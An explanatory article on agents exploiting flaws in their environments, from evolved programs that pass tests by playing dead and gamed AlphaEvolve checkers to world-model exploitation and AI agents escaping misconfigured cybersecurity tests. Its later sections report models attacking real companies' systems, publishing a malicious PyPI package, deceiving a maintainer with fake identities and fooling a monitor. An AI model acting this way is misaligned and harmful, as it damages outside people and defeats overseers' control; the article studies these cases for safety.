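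An agent can sometimes crash other programs even if it has no access to files. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player could output only moves, but it often won by making a legal move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their copies of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the game.

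### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria studied evolution in populations of self-copying programs, which could copy themselves faster by performing certain calculations. He wanted to study how they adapted to high mutation rates without any change in copying speed, so whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, ran the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Programs that got past this test still evolved.

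Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants stopped copying when they received them. These mutants passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. The organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested, because the test deleted the fast mutants that kept copying normally and spared those that happened to stop in response to its inputs.

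Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main one, so the organisms could not use the inputs to tell the two apart. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. The organisms now performed the useful calculations only some of the time, so a fast mutant could pass the test by luck.

A simple model shows why randomising the test was not enough. Suppose an organism performs the calculation with probability *q*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *q*, and afterwards gets the benefit a fraction *q* of the time. Its expected benefit is proportional to

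*q*(1 − *q*),

which is greatest at *q* = ½, where it equals 0.25. If the organism has to pass *k* separate tests, the expression becomes *q*(1 − *q*)ᵏ, and the best value of *q* is 1/(*k* + 1). With ten tests, an organism does best by performing the calculation about 9% of the time, and the expected benefit falls to about 0.035. More tests make cheating rarer and less profitable, but selection still favours a little of it.

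Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Organisms could no longer gain by behaving differently in the test, because elimination now depended on their copying speed in the main environment.

### A checker with gaps

The same kind of problem has appeared in recent mathematical research. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, and a checking program runs the results and scores the mathematical objects they produce. The programs are often search methods, and one may try millions of objects within its time limit, so it is likely to find an error in the checker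 even if few objects trigger it.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because a checker tested a condition, such as positivity, only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. In an invented example, a curve must stay above zero between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, and the checker tests 11 evenly spaced points. The curve cos(20π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at all of them, but it drops to −1 halfway between each pair. A checker with 101 points would reject that curve but still pass cos(200π*x*).

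Limiting how steep the curve may be closes this gap. If the slope never exceeds *L* and the checked points are *h* apart, every part of the curve is within *h*/2 of a checked point, so the curve can fall at most *Lh*/2 below the value there. A checker that requires a value above *Lh*/2 at every checked point therefore accepts only curves that stay above zero. The slope of cos(20π*x*) reaches about 63, so with points 0.1 apart the curve would need a value above 3.1 at each of them, and it fails because it never exceeds 1. The stricter checker also rejects some valid curves.

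Another loophole arose when scores depended on cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable. A program could score well by finding questions that the model answered wrongly in its favour.

Some mathematical problems allow an exact check. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, dealt with discrete objects, so the checker did not have to approximate a continuous condition. The paper still leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend and to prove any general result. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues went further and used another system, AlphaProof, to turn a proof about one of AlphaEvolve's constructions into a form that a computer could verify line by line. This was possible only because the proof was fairly simple.

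### Better physics and its limits

For the twitching swimmers, a small change to the Euler method would have removed most of the free energy. The simulator updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

*x*(new) = *x* + *h* · *v*(new).

For the weight on a spring, the quantity *v*² + *ω*²*x*² − *hω*²*xv* then stays exactly constant. With *ω* = 20 and *h* = 0.01, the energy still rises and falls during each swing, but it never gets more than about 22% above its lowest value, and the error does not build up. The method becomes unstable only when *hω* exceeds 2, which at this step size would require a twitch more than ten times as fast.

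Shortening the steps of the original method works less well. The energy grows each second by a factor of roughly e^(*ω*²*h*). Making the steps a tenth as long reduces the gain of the *ω* = 20 twitch from fiftyfold to about 1.5-fold. But a twitch with *ω* = 63, about ten swings a second, would again gain about fiftyfold, and a search could still find it.

A designer can also have the simulator compare the change in total energy at every step with the work done by the creature's motors, and throw out any run with an unexplained surplus. A limit of 1% per step would catch the 4% twitch and ignore the slow movement's 0.01%. But a movement that gained 0.5% per step would pass and raise the total energy by about 65% in a second, so the check should also add up the surplus over the whole run.

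An energy check should also catch robots that bounce out of the floor, but not every exploit creates energy. Sims's falling creatures gained their speed by losing height. A box-surfing seeker moved by a force that its designers had allowed it to apply, so a check that counted this force as motor work would not flag it. Feldt's controllers might also have passed if the check had used the same false zero as the scoring program.

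Fixing one error may only expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy, using the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### Making quirks unreliable

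Designers who want to move a controller from a simulator to a real robot can also make the simulator's quirks too unreliable to use. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) sets out conditions under which a controller bred in simulation should work in reality. The designer decides which features of the simulation match the real world well enough for a controller to depend on, and varies the rest at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on a quirk then does well in some trials and badly in others.

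Suppose one gait covers 10 metres with or without a simulator quirk, and another covers 30 metres when the quirk is present but 2 when it is absent. If the quirk is always present, selection favours the second gait. If it occurs in one trial out of ten, the second gait averages 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 metres, and selection favours the first.

Jakobi tested the approach on a gantry robot, which had to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle. Controllers that performed reliably in the simulation also worked robustly on the real robot, despite very noisy conditions. For the earlier paper *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a detailed simulation of a small two-wheeled robot from measurements of the real machine. Simulated behaviour carried over best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise, so more noise was not always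 better.

The Qbert case shows that an exploit can succeed despite noise if its reward is large enough. Each game began with a random delay, and the bug worked in only 8 of the 30 test games, yet the network's average score was almost 16 times that of the next-best training run. Ranking networks by their median score over many games would not have rewarded this exploit, because the network scored low in most of them. Jakobi's requirement that a controller be reliably fit is stricter than requiring a high average.

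To prevent an exploit, noise also has to affect the broken feature. Baker and colleagues varied the walls, boxes, starting positions and team sizes, but agents could push themselves along in mid-air in every version of the room. More variety even seems to have helped the agents discover the exploit here. Designers have no reason to vary a rule they don't suspect is wrong.

The other usual precautions have a similar weakness. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* lists the advice to add noise, base simulations on measurements from a physical robot, and calibrate them against that robot. Calibration compares the simulator with the robot only during movements that somebody thought to try, so it could confirm that the simulator handles ordinary swimming correctly and miss what happens when a creature twitches. A video game or a mathematical checker has no physical original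 to compare with.

### How common are these exploits?

The collected cases can't show how often evolved creatures and trained agents exploit simulator errors. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose a selection they call "greatest hits". Researchers who had never seen such an error had nothing to submit. But the ordinary scientific literature leaves out many cases, because researchers usually fix the bug and publish only the experiment that worked. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would at least include those with no anecdote to report.

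The training runs in *Back to Basics* are a small sample that was not selected for bugs, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose the eight games to cover a range of difficulty. Their main comparison had 48 runs, three for each game with each of two evolutionary methods. Only one run's average score suggests that it used the million-point bug. This is weak evidence about other simulators, because people had played these games for decades before the experiment. Errors are probably more common in a world that a research group has just written. OpenAI said in its announcement of the hide-and-seek work that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine, but this was an impression rather than a count.

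Any count would also miss the exploits that nobody noticed. Most of the known ones look absurd on video or produce impossible scores. If a simulator error made a normal-looking gait 5% faster, researchers would probably assume the gait was just slightly better.

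## Can an agent exploit a world model it has learned?

A world model, or learned simulator, is usually a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next, given its past observations and the action it takes. Researchers can build one for a robot or a game without programming the physics by hand. It can also contain exploration, because the agent makes its risky attempts inside the model, where it can't break anything real, and acts outside only on plans that succeeded there. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) recommends this kind of training for robots, because a half-trained agent is often unsafe in the physical world.

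A learned model is reliable only in situations that its training data cover. If the recordings of the two-legged robot contain only gentle steps, the model has to extrapolate to hard ones, and some of its predictions will be too favourable. A search for the highest predicted score picks out those predictions. Researchers call this model exploitation. It resembles a simulator exploit, except that the error is spread across the weights of a network, so there is no faulty line of code to correct.

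Model exploitation harms nobody during training. But the rule of acting only on plans that succeed in the model does not exclude plans that rely on the model's errors, because those plans succeed in the model too.

### Monsters that never fired

The classic case is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used Take Cover, a scenario based on the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the game.

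Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then replaced the game with the second network and used an evolutionary method to train a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive in it as long as possible.

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that stopped the monsters from firing in some runs. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved so that it vanished. These movements don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually lead to states unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. They also gave the controller the model's internal memory as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

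Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by adding randomness. The network predicts several possible next moments, such as a monster firing or staying put, and the program draws one of them. At a low setting of a parameter called the temperature, the program nearly always draws the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes the others more common. As with noise in hand-written simulators, a trick that works only sometimes is less useful to the agent. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

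| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | +1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | +1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controller with the best score in the model did slightly worse than chance. At temperature 0.10, however, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did, because sampling never produced the less likely outcome. The result at that temperature therefore reflects a broken model rather than a trick the controller had to discover. Nobody could have distinguished the two from scores in the model alone.

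At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the actual game, and the controller scored higher in the game than it had in training. At higher temperatures, the model was so hard that the controller learned less. Identifying 1.15 as the best setting required testing controllers in the actual game. Such tests are harmless in Doom but might not be with a robot.

### The best of many guesses

Exploitation doesn't require a strange policy or an unusual flaw. It follows from choosing the highest of many imperfect estimates.

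Even if a world model's estimate of each plan's value has a random error that averages zero, the plan with the highest estimate will be overestimated on average, because an error in a plan's favor helps it come first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If *N* plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the top plan is overestimated by an average of about 1.5*σ* for *N* = 10, 2.5*σ* for *N* = 100 and 3.2*σ* for *N* = 1,000. For example, if every plan is worth 100 and *σ* is 10, the highest of 1,000 estimates will average about 132, although the plan chosen is still worth 100.

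When plans really do differ, searching still helps, but by less than it promises. If true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation *s*, then on average the real share of the winner's apparent lead is

*s*² / (*s*² + *σ*²).

With *s* = *σ* = 10, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears about 46 better than average but is really about 23 better.

Thin data make the problem worse because the model makes larger errors on unfamiliar plans. Suppose there are 990 familiar plans with errors of standard deviation 1 and 10 unfamiliar ones with errors of standard deviation 10, and every plan is truly worth 100. The best-looking familiar plan would appear to be worth about 103, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 115. Even without a bonus for novelty, a planner would choose an unfamiliar plan about 99% of the time, although such plans make up only 1% of the options.

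Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give the robotics version. Their "simulation optimization bias" is

*b* = E[max *Ĵₙ*(*θ*)] − max E[*J*(*θ*, *ξ*)] ≥ 0.

*θ* is the policy's settings, and *ξ* is the physical quantities, such as mass and friction, that the designer draws at random. *J* is the score under one draw, and *Ĵₙ* is the average over *n* draws. The first term is the expected simulated score of the policy that scores best in the *n* simulators, and the second is what the truly best policy achieves. The bias can't be negative, because the truly best policy is always among the candidates and its simulated score is correct on average. The highest simulated score must therefore be at least as high on average.

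For example, a floor may be rough or slippery with equal probability. Gait A covers 12 metres on a rough floor and 4 on a slippery one, gait B does the reverse, and gait C covers 9 on either. C is best on average, since A and B average 8. But an engineer who tests the gaits on one simulated floor will always choose A or B, because one of them scores 12 there. The bias is 12 − 9 = 3 metres, and the engineer's disappointment is 12 − 8 = 4 metres, because the chosen gait averages 8. With two randomly drawn floors the bias falls to 1.5 metres, and with three it falls to 1.

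Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks as *n* grows, and they use an estimate of it to decide when to stop training. Their policies, trained only in simulation, balanced a ball and a pole on real equipment. But the theory assumes that reality lies within the range of the simulators, so drawing more simulators doesn't help if they all have the same collision bug.

### How accurate would a model have to be?

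*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model must put some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or rates them all the same. The proof covers policies that can vary continuously in worlds with finitely many states and actions. Outside the two exceptions, a model cannot merely rate some unequal policies as equal without ever preferring the worse of two. A small change to some policy will raise its score in the model and lower its real score. This remains true if the agent considers only policies close to the best.

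A wrongly ordered pair may differ by a trivial amount, so the paper also asks when large reversals are impossible. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the longest safe horizon is

*H* = ½ [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)].

The horizon is roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account. *ε* is the reversal the designer tolerates, and *δ* is the model's largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes, in any situation and after any action. If the designer tolerates a reversal worth one step's full reward (*ε* = 1), a model with *δ* = 1% is safe for a horizon of 11 steps. A model a hundred times as accurate (*δ* = 0.01%) is safe for 101.

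Because *δ* measures the model's worst error anywhere, a single region with little data can undermine the guarantee. As *δ* approaches 1, the safe horizon falls to two steps. Over longer horizons an agent may still behave well, but the theorem no longer rules out a large reversal.

### What the remedies cost

One common defence is to train an ensemble, meaning several models that learn separately. Their predictions usually agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are thin, so the planner can rank plans by

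average prediction − *λ* × disagreement,

where *λ* sets the degree of caution. With *λ* = 1, a familiar plan that promises 10 with a disagreement of 1 beats an unfamiliar plan that promises 14 with a disagreement of 8, by 9 to 6. If the unfamiliar plan really is worth 14, the agent loses 4 and never finds out. Other methods make the values themselves pessimistic, either by assuming the worst plausible outcome or by treating a very uncertain step as a dead end. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, object that such caution limits exploration and generalisation, which are what make learned models attractive.

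Ensembles also miss errors that their members share. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) tested a similar weakness in statistical models. It used one model to choose a policy, then re-evaluated that policy with new models fitted to resampled versions of the original data. With one simple type of model, the new estimates were as inflated as the original estimate. More flexible types removed only part of the bias.

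*HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robots, uses a separate network to estimate how badly the world model is hallucinating, on a scale *H*, and multiplies the reward by 1 − *αH*. With *α* = 1, an imagined success with *H* = 0.8 receives only a fifth of its reward. But this network is also learned, so a policy might find errors that it fails to detect. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict filter of this kind discards useful imagined experience, while a loose one admits states that the world model cannot predict.

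Shorter imagined runs give errors less time to build up. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, 90% of runs are still correct after 10 steps, but only 37% after 100. However, with short runs the agent can't account for delayed consequences unless it relies on another learned estimate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) provides some evidence that short runs work. On a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the model's predicted returns were close to the actual ones. The paper attributes this to short predictions and replanning at every step. The comparison covered a single task, with ten test episodes for each of three training runs.

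Training the world model on fresh real data addresses the cause. The data must come from the current policy, because a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out. They should also include failures. *VLAW* (2026) attributes over-optimistic world models to training data made up mostly of successful demonstrations, and adds the robot's own successes and failures. However, the robot must act in the real world to collect these data before anyone knows whether its policy is safe. The method also may not work. When *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced it on one task, the policy's success rate fell, and the researchers began screening imagined runs for whether they matched the robot's actions.

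Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair the model without new trials by having a judge pick the more realistic of two imagined runs. The judge isn't asked which run is the better solution, because a run that reaches the goal by passing through a wall would look better. Training a model from nothing this way took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 real transitions. Focusing on places where an ensemble disagreed required far fewer comparisons, and 1,600 raised an existing model's accuracy on 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. The judge in these tests was a program that knew the true rules, so human judges might do worse. The experiment measured prediction errors and uncertainty but didn't test whether an agent could still exploit the model, which matters because a planner would search for the remaining errors.

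### Curiosity has the opposite sign

A novelty bonus based on prediction error adds reward where the model predicts badly, while pessimism subtracts reward in much the same places. If a designer applies both to the same decision, they partly cancel, and the larger one determines what the agent does.

Curiosity inside the model is especially risky because it leads the agent to situations where imagined results are least reliable, and nothing in an imagined run can correct them. *WoVR+* (2026) finds that even ordinary random exploration can worsen the errors of a robot's world model by making the robot's movements less smooth.

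The usual remedy is for the agent to explore widely while collecting real data but plan cautiously. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest rewarding the agent in the real game for reaching situations the model predicts badly, then retraining the model on the resulting data. They did not need this for Take Cover, where random play covered enough of the game. In harder environments, this exploration would bring back the danger that the model was supposed to remove, because the agent would seek out unfamiliar situations in the real world.

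### Robots and games in generated video

Since 2025, researchers have trained agents inside large models that generate video in response to actions. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4, a 2-billion-parameter system, on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. The agent practised only inside the model. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond without practising in the game. Dreamer 4 also did better than a version that only imitated the human players, so at least some of what it learned in the model applied to the game.

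Human testers completed 14 of 16 tasks inside the model, but it could draw on only the last 9.6 seconds and sometimes changed items in the player's inventory. To avoid optimistic results, Hafner and colleagues trained the model's predictions on ordinary play and not just on successful sequences. They also penalised the agent for straying far from human behaviour. Such a penalty keeps the agent near the data but makes it somewhat less able to find new strategies.

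*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct view of exploitation in robot arms, showing a video model that generates a successful grasp where the real robot fails. As safeguards, Jiang and colleagues start some imagined runs close to the critical moments of a task and update the model once with data from the improved policy. On one type of arm, their training raised real successes from 46 of 90 trials to 72, compared with 58 for an earlier method without these safeguards. On a second, less precise arm, it raised successes from 14 to 26, compared with 17 for the earlier method. Jiang and colleagues blame the earlier method's small gains on hallucination. But *WoVR* also used a different and more accurate video model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed.

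Measuring exploitation requires comparing an agent's success rate in the real world with its success rate inside the model. If a robot arm succeeds in 80% of real trials, a 100% success rate in imagined ones would suggest a serious problem, but 82% would not. Ha and Schmidhuber published both real and imagined results in 2018, but such pairs still seem to be rare for large video models. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, calls model exploitation a central concern. *WoVR+*, the successor to Jiang and colleagues' system, still describes imagined successes that fail on real robots and errors that build up over long tasks.

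## How have agents reached real systems from misconfigured tests?

A language-model agent that can run commands may do real harm during the test itself, unlike a policy that trains inside a world model. The agents described here got out of their tests through existing connections, which had usually been left open by mistake.

### A challenge that failed to start

OpenAI (2024) described an early case in the safety report published with its o1 models on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had tested o1-preview on more than a hundred CTF challenges. The incident involved a "pre-mitigation" model, a research version without the extra safety training that the released models received.

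In one attempt, the model was supposed to break into software in a separate container, but a bug in OpenAI's testing system stopped the container from starting. When the model could not connect, it treated this as a possible network fault and scanned the network for its target. Because of a misconfiguration, it was able to find and reach the management interface of the software that ran the containers.

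The model used this interface to list the containers, identify the broken one and briefly try to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the challenge with a start-up command altered to write the flag to the copy's log. The model read the flag there without finding the vulnerability that the challenge was about.

OpenAI calls the behaviour benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting that it expects from its models. It also says the behaviour shows key elements of power seeking and of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access. The model had an impossible goal, gained access to the host and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

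These interpretations are compatible. The model used its access only to repair the challenge and get the flag, so nothing suggests that it sought access for its own sake. But an agent that gathers access whenever a task is blocked can still cause harm, and how much depends largely on what it can reach.

The model crossed the boundary of the exercise, but OpenAI states that its testing system remained secure and that this security did not depend on the isolation between container and host or on the virtual machine around them. The case doesn't show how strong OpenAI's other protections were, because the model already had its flag and had no need to get past them.

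The model in the incident had limited hacking ability. The final o1-preview, which performed about as well, solved 43% of the high-school challenges, 7% of the professional ones and none at college level, with 12 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low and noted that most of the solutions its o1 models found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen.

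### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped all the tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which spanned six runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs reviewed.

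All three happened in test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests for AI developers and helps run them. Each was a CTF exercise about a fictional company. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither company knew it. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation and Claude could not reach the internet. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

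Anthropic had switched off the filters that block misuse of its public products, as is usual in tests of a model's capabilities. However, these models had received their safety training, unlike the version of o1-preview in the 2024 case. Anthropic ran the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so its own systems were better protected from the agents than other people's systems on the internet.

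Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a more thorough account from September, adds that each run involved a single agent actively working for about 10 to 34 hours.

### A real company with a fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 2,000 actions and spent about the first 1,800 attacking the intended target without finding the user's name. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the live website of a real company with almost the same name.

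The model broke in, downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user account. Resetting the sandbox could not restore the account. The model lost access about 150 actions after finding the site, when the company's server stopped responding. Three other runs of the same test also attacked this company. Together, the four runs extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

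The task may have encouraged the model to search through personal data. The flag was a user's name, so any of the 433 users the model counted in the real database could have been the answer. In all four runs the model recognised that the system was real but carried on.

### A package that ran on 15 real systems

Claude Mythos 5 learned from a document in its test environment that a user at the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which people install most Python software, and wait for the user to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether this was the intended solution but finds it plausible. If so, isolating the test properly would have required an imitation of PyPI.

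The model reached the real internet at about its 30th action and had settled on the plan by its 70th. It needed more than 1,300 further actions to publish anything, mainly because it had to register an account. It looked for an email provider that would accept it, then for a phone number it could use to sign up for an email account. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a free email service that worked.

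PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. Before the removal, one company's scanner leaked its credentials from the sandbox to the model, which used them to get into a live database.

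The run ended when the session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package. Neither PyPI's response nor anyone at Anthropic had stopped it. There was plenty of time to intervene. The model published its first package about three-quarters of the way through its 1,881 actions. If the actions were evenly spaced, it had been on the internet for at least seven hours by then, even if this was the shortest of the runs.

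The programmer Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, considers the Mythos 5 run the most concerning of the three incidents and concludes that AI developers need to watch their sandboxes closely. In September, Anthropic said this run concerned it most too, because of the model's behaviour rather than the amount of data it took.

### A target that shut down after 24 hours

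The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic does not plan to release and expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. The model used a gateway to reach the machines it had been told to attack. Those machines were connected to the internet, so the model could get online through them. Checking only the agent's own machine for a direct internet connection would have missed this route.

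The test environment was configured to shut down the target machine after 24 hours, which happened while the agent was still working. The agent searched for its target and scanned roughly 9,000 other machines online. It then used basic techniques to break into an application run by an unrelated organisation, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. The September assessment originally reported that the agent had entered several neighbouring systems, but a correction the next day reduced this to one.

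More than 200 actions after its first break-in, the model recognised the name of a real company, decided the company was out of scope and stopped attacking it. It was the only one of the three models to stop on its own. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model usually continued the attack.

### The incident that the first search missed

The July count was too low. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search its records quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The missing set contained another incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. It dated from January 2026, whereas in July Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents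 to April.

Again, the prompt said that there was no internet access. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and its task impossible, by giving the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised this and tried to end the task with a command meant for that purpose, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the program that ran the test. The model tried to give up seven more times.

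It also kept looking for another way to the flag, and found the same route to the internet that the research model would later use. It got into an outside party's machine and found a password there that gave it administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model reached the test's limit on how much text it could process.

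Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Seven runs in 481 million can't be treated as an escape rate, because most of these agents probably had neither an open connection nor a reason to attack anything. The result makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked another serious case, but it depends on an automated reviewer's judgement. A different monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 run would probably have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The search also doesn't rule out milder incidents.

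### The same testing partner at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular of its findings, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. According to OpenAI (2026), its models had also been told that they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had left them connected. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account on 4 August.

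This may have been the same website that Opus 4.7 attacked. The descriptions are very similar, and Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Neither company has named the site.

OpenAI adds that Irregular reported related incidents involving other laboratories in the same testing environment. All five incidents at the two developers happened in environments from one supplier, and at least two involved the same route out. They are therefore better evidence that different models will find the same hole than that many test environments are open by mistake. They also show the risk of sharing a supplier, since one faulty environment can expose several developers' tests.

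### What outsiders have been able to check

Most information about the Anthropic incidents comes from Anthropic, which has released the transcript of the PyPI run but has not named the organisations that its models attacked. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether this summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. OpenAI's account of the Irregular case makes a stunt by Anthropic less plausible, but OpenAI also sells models.

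METR's investigation should provide a more independent check. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation yet. It published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

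### An open connection at the UK institute

AISI, a government body, describes the other large case in its *Incident Report*. The institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. In the tests it ran from 25 to 28 July 2026, agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. They could download tools from the internet, as a human attacker would.

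The prompt was more specific than those in the Irregular tests. According to OpenAI, it identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were out of scope. But AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. The institute's technical report lists this among five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That leaves one such run among the other 79, so both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions must have occurred in it. The difference between models given the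 same kind of task is large, although the 79 runs involved more than one model.

In the most serious behaviour described in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. They created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. Unlike an agent attacking a website, these agents had to get past a human reviewer, whom they tried to deceive.

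In one action, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another laboratory's agent had left in public view, to find out whether a system in the simulated network was checking an outside service for updates. It also tried to get around limits on an outside service and registered accounts with other providers. In its other action, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the simulated network, but the setup didn't work. Because one agent had used a key that another left behind, wiping each agent's sandbox between runs would not have kept the runs separate.

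According to the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, the attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting real-world harm. But Anthropic writes that Mythos 5's actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true if, for example, someone spent time dealing with a false identity but never approved the code.

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers out of its systems. Staff stopped the tests, isolated the machines involved and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. This was faster than in the Anthropic cases, but the tests had already been running for three days. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated.

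These runs are hard to classify as either unintended access or break-out. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but intended their attacks to stay inside the simulated network, so they escaped only when they used the connection to act on outside people and systems. No technical control enforced that limit, which makes the case closer to unintended access.

### How the cases compare

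| Case | What was open | Who left it open | Could the agent solve the task within scope? | How the case was discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | Container-management interface | OpenAI, by mistake | No, the target never started | OpenAI has not said |
| Early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Internet access | Anthropic and Irregular, by mistake | Not after the model cut off its target | Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR |
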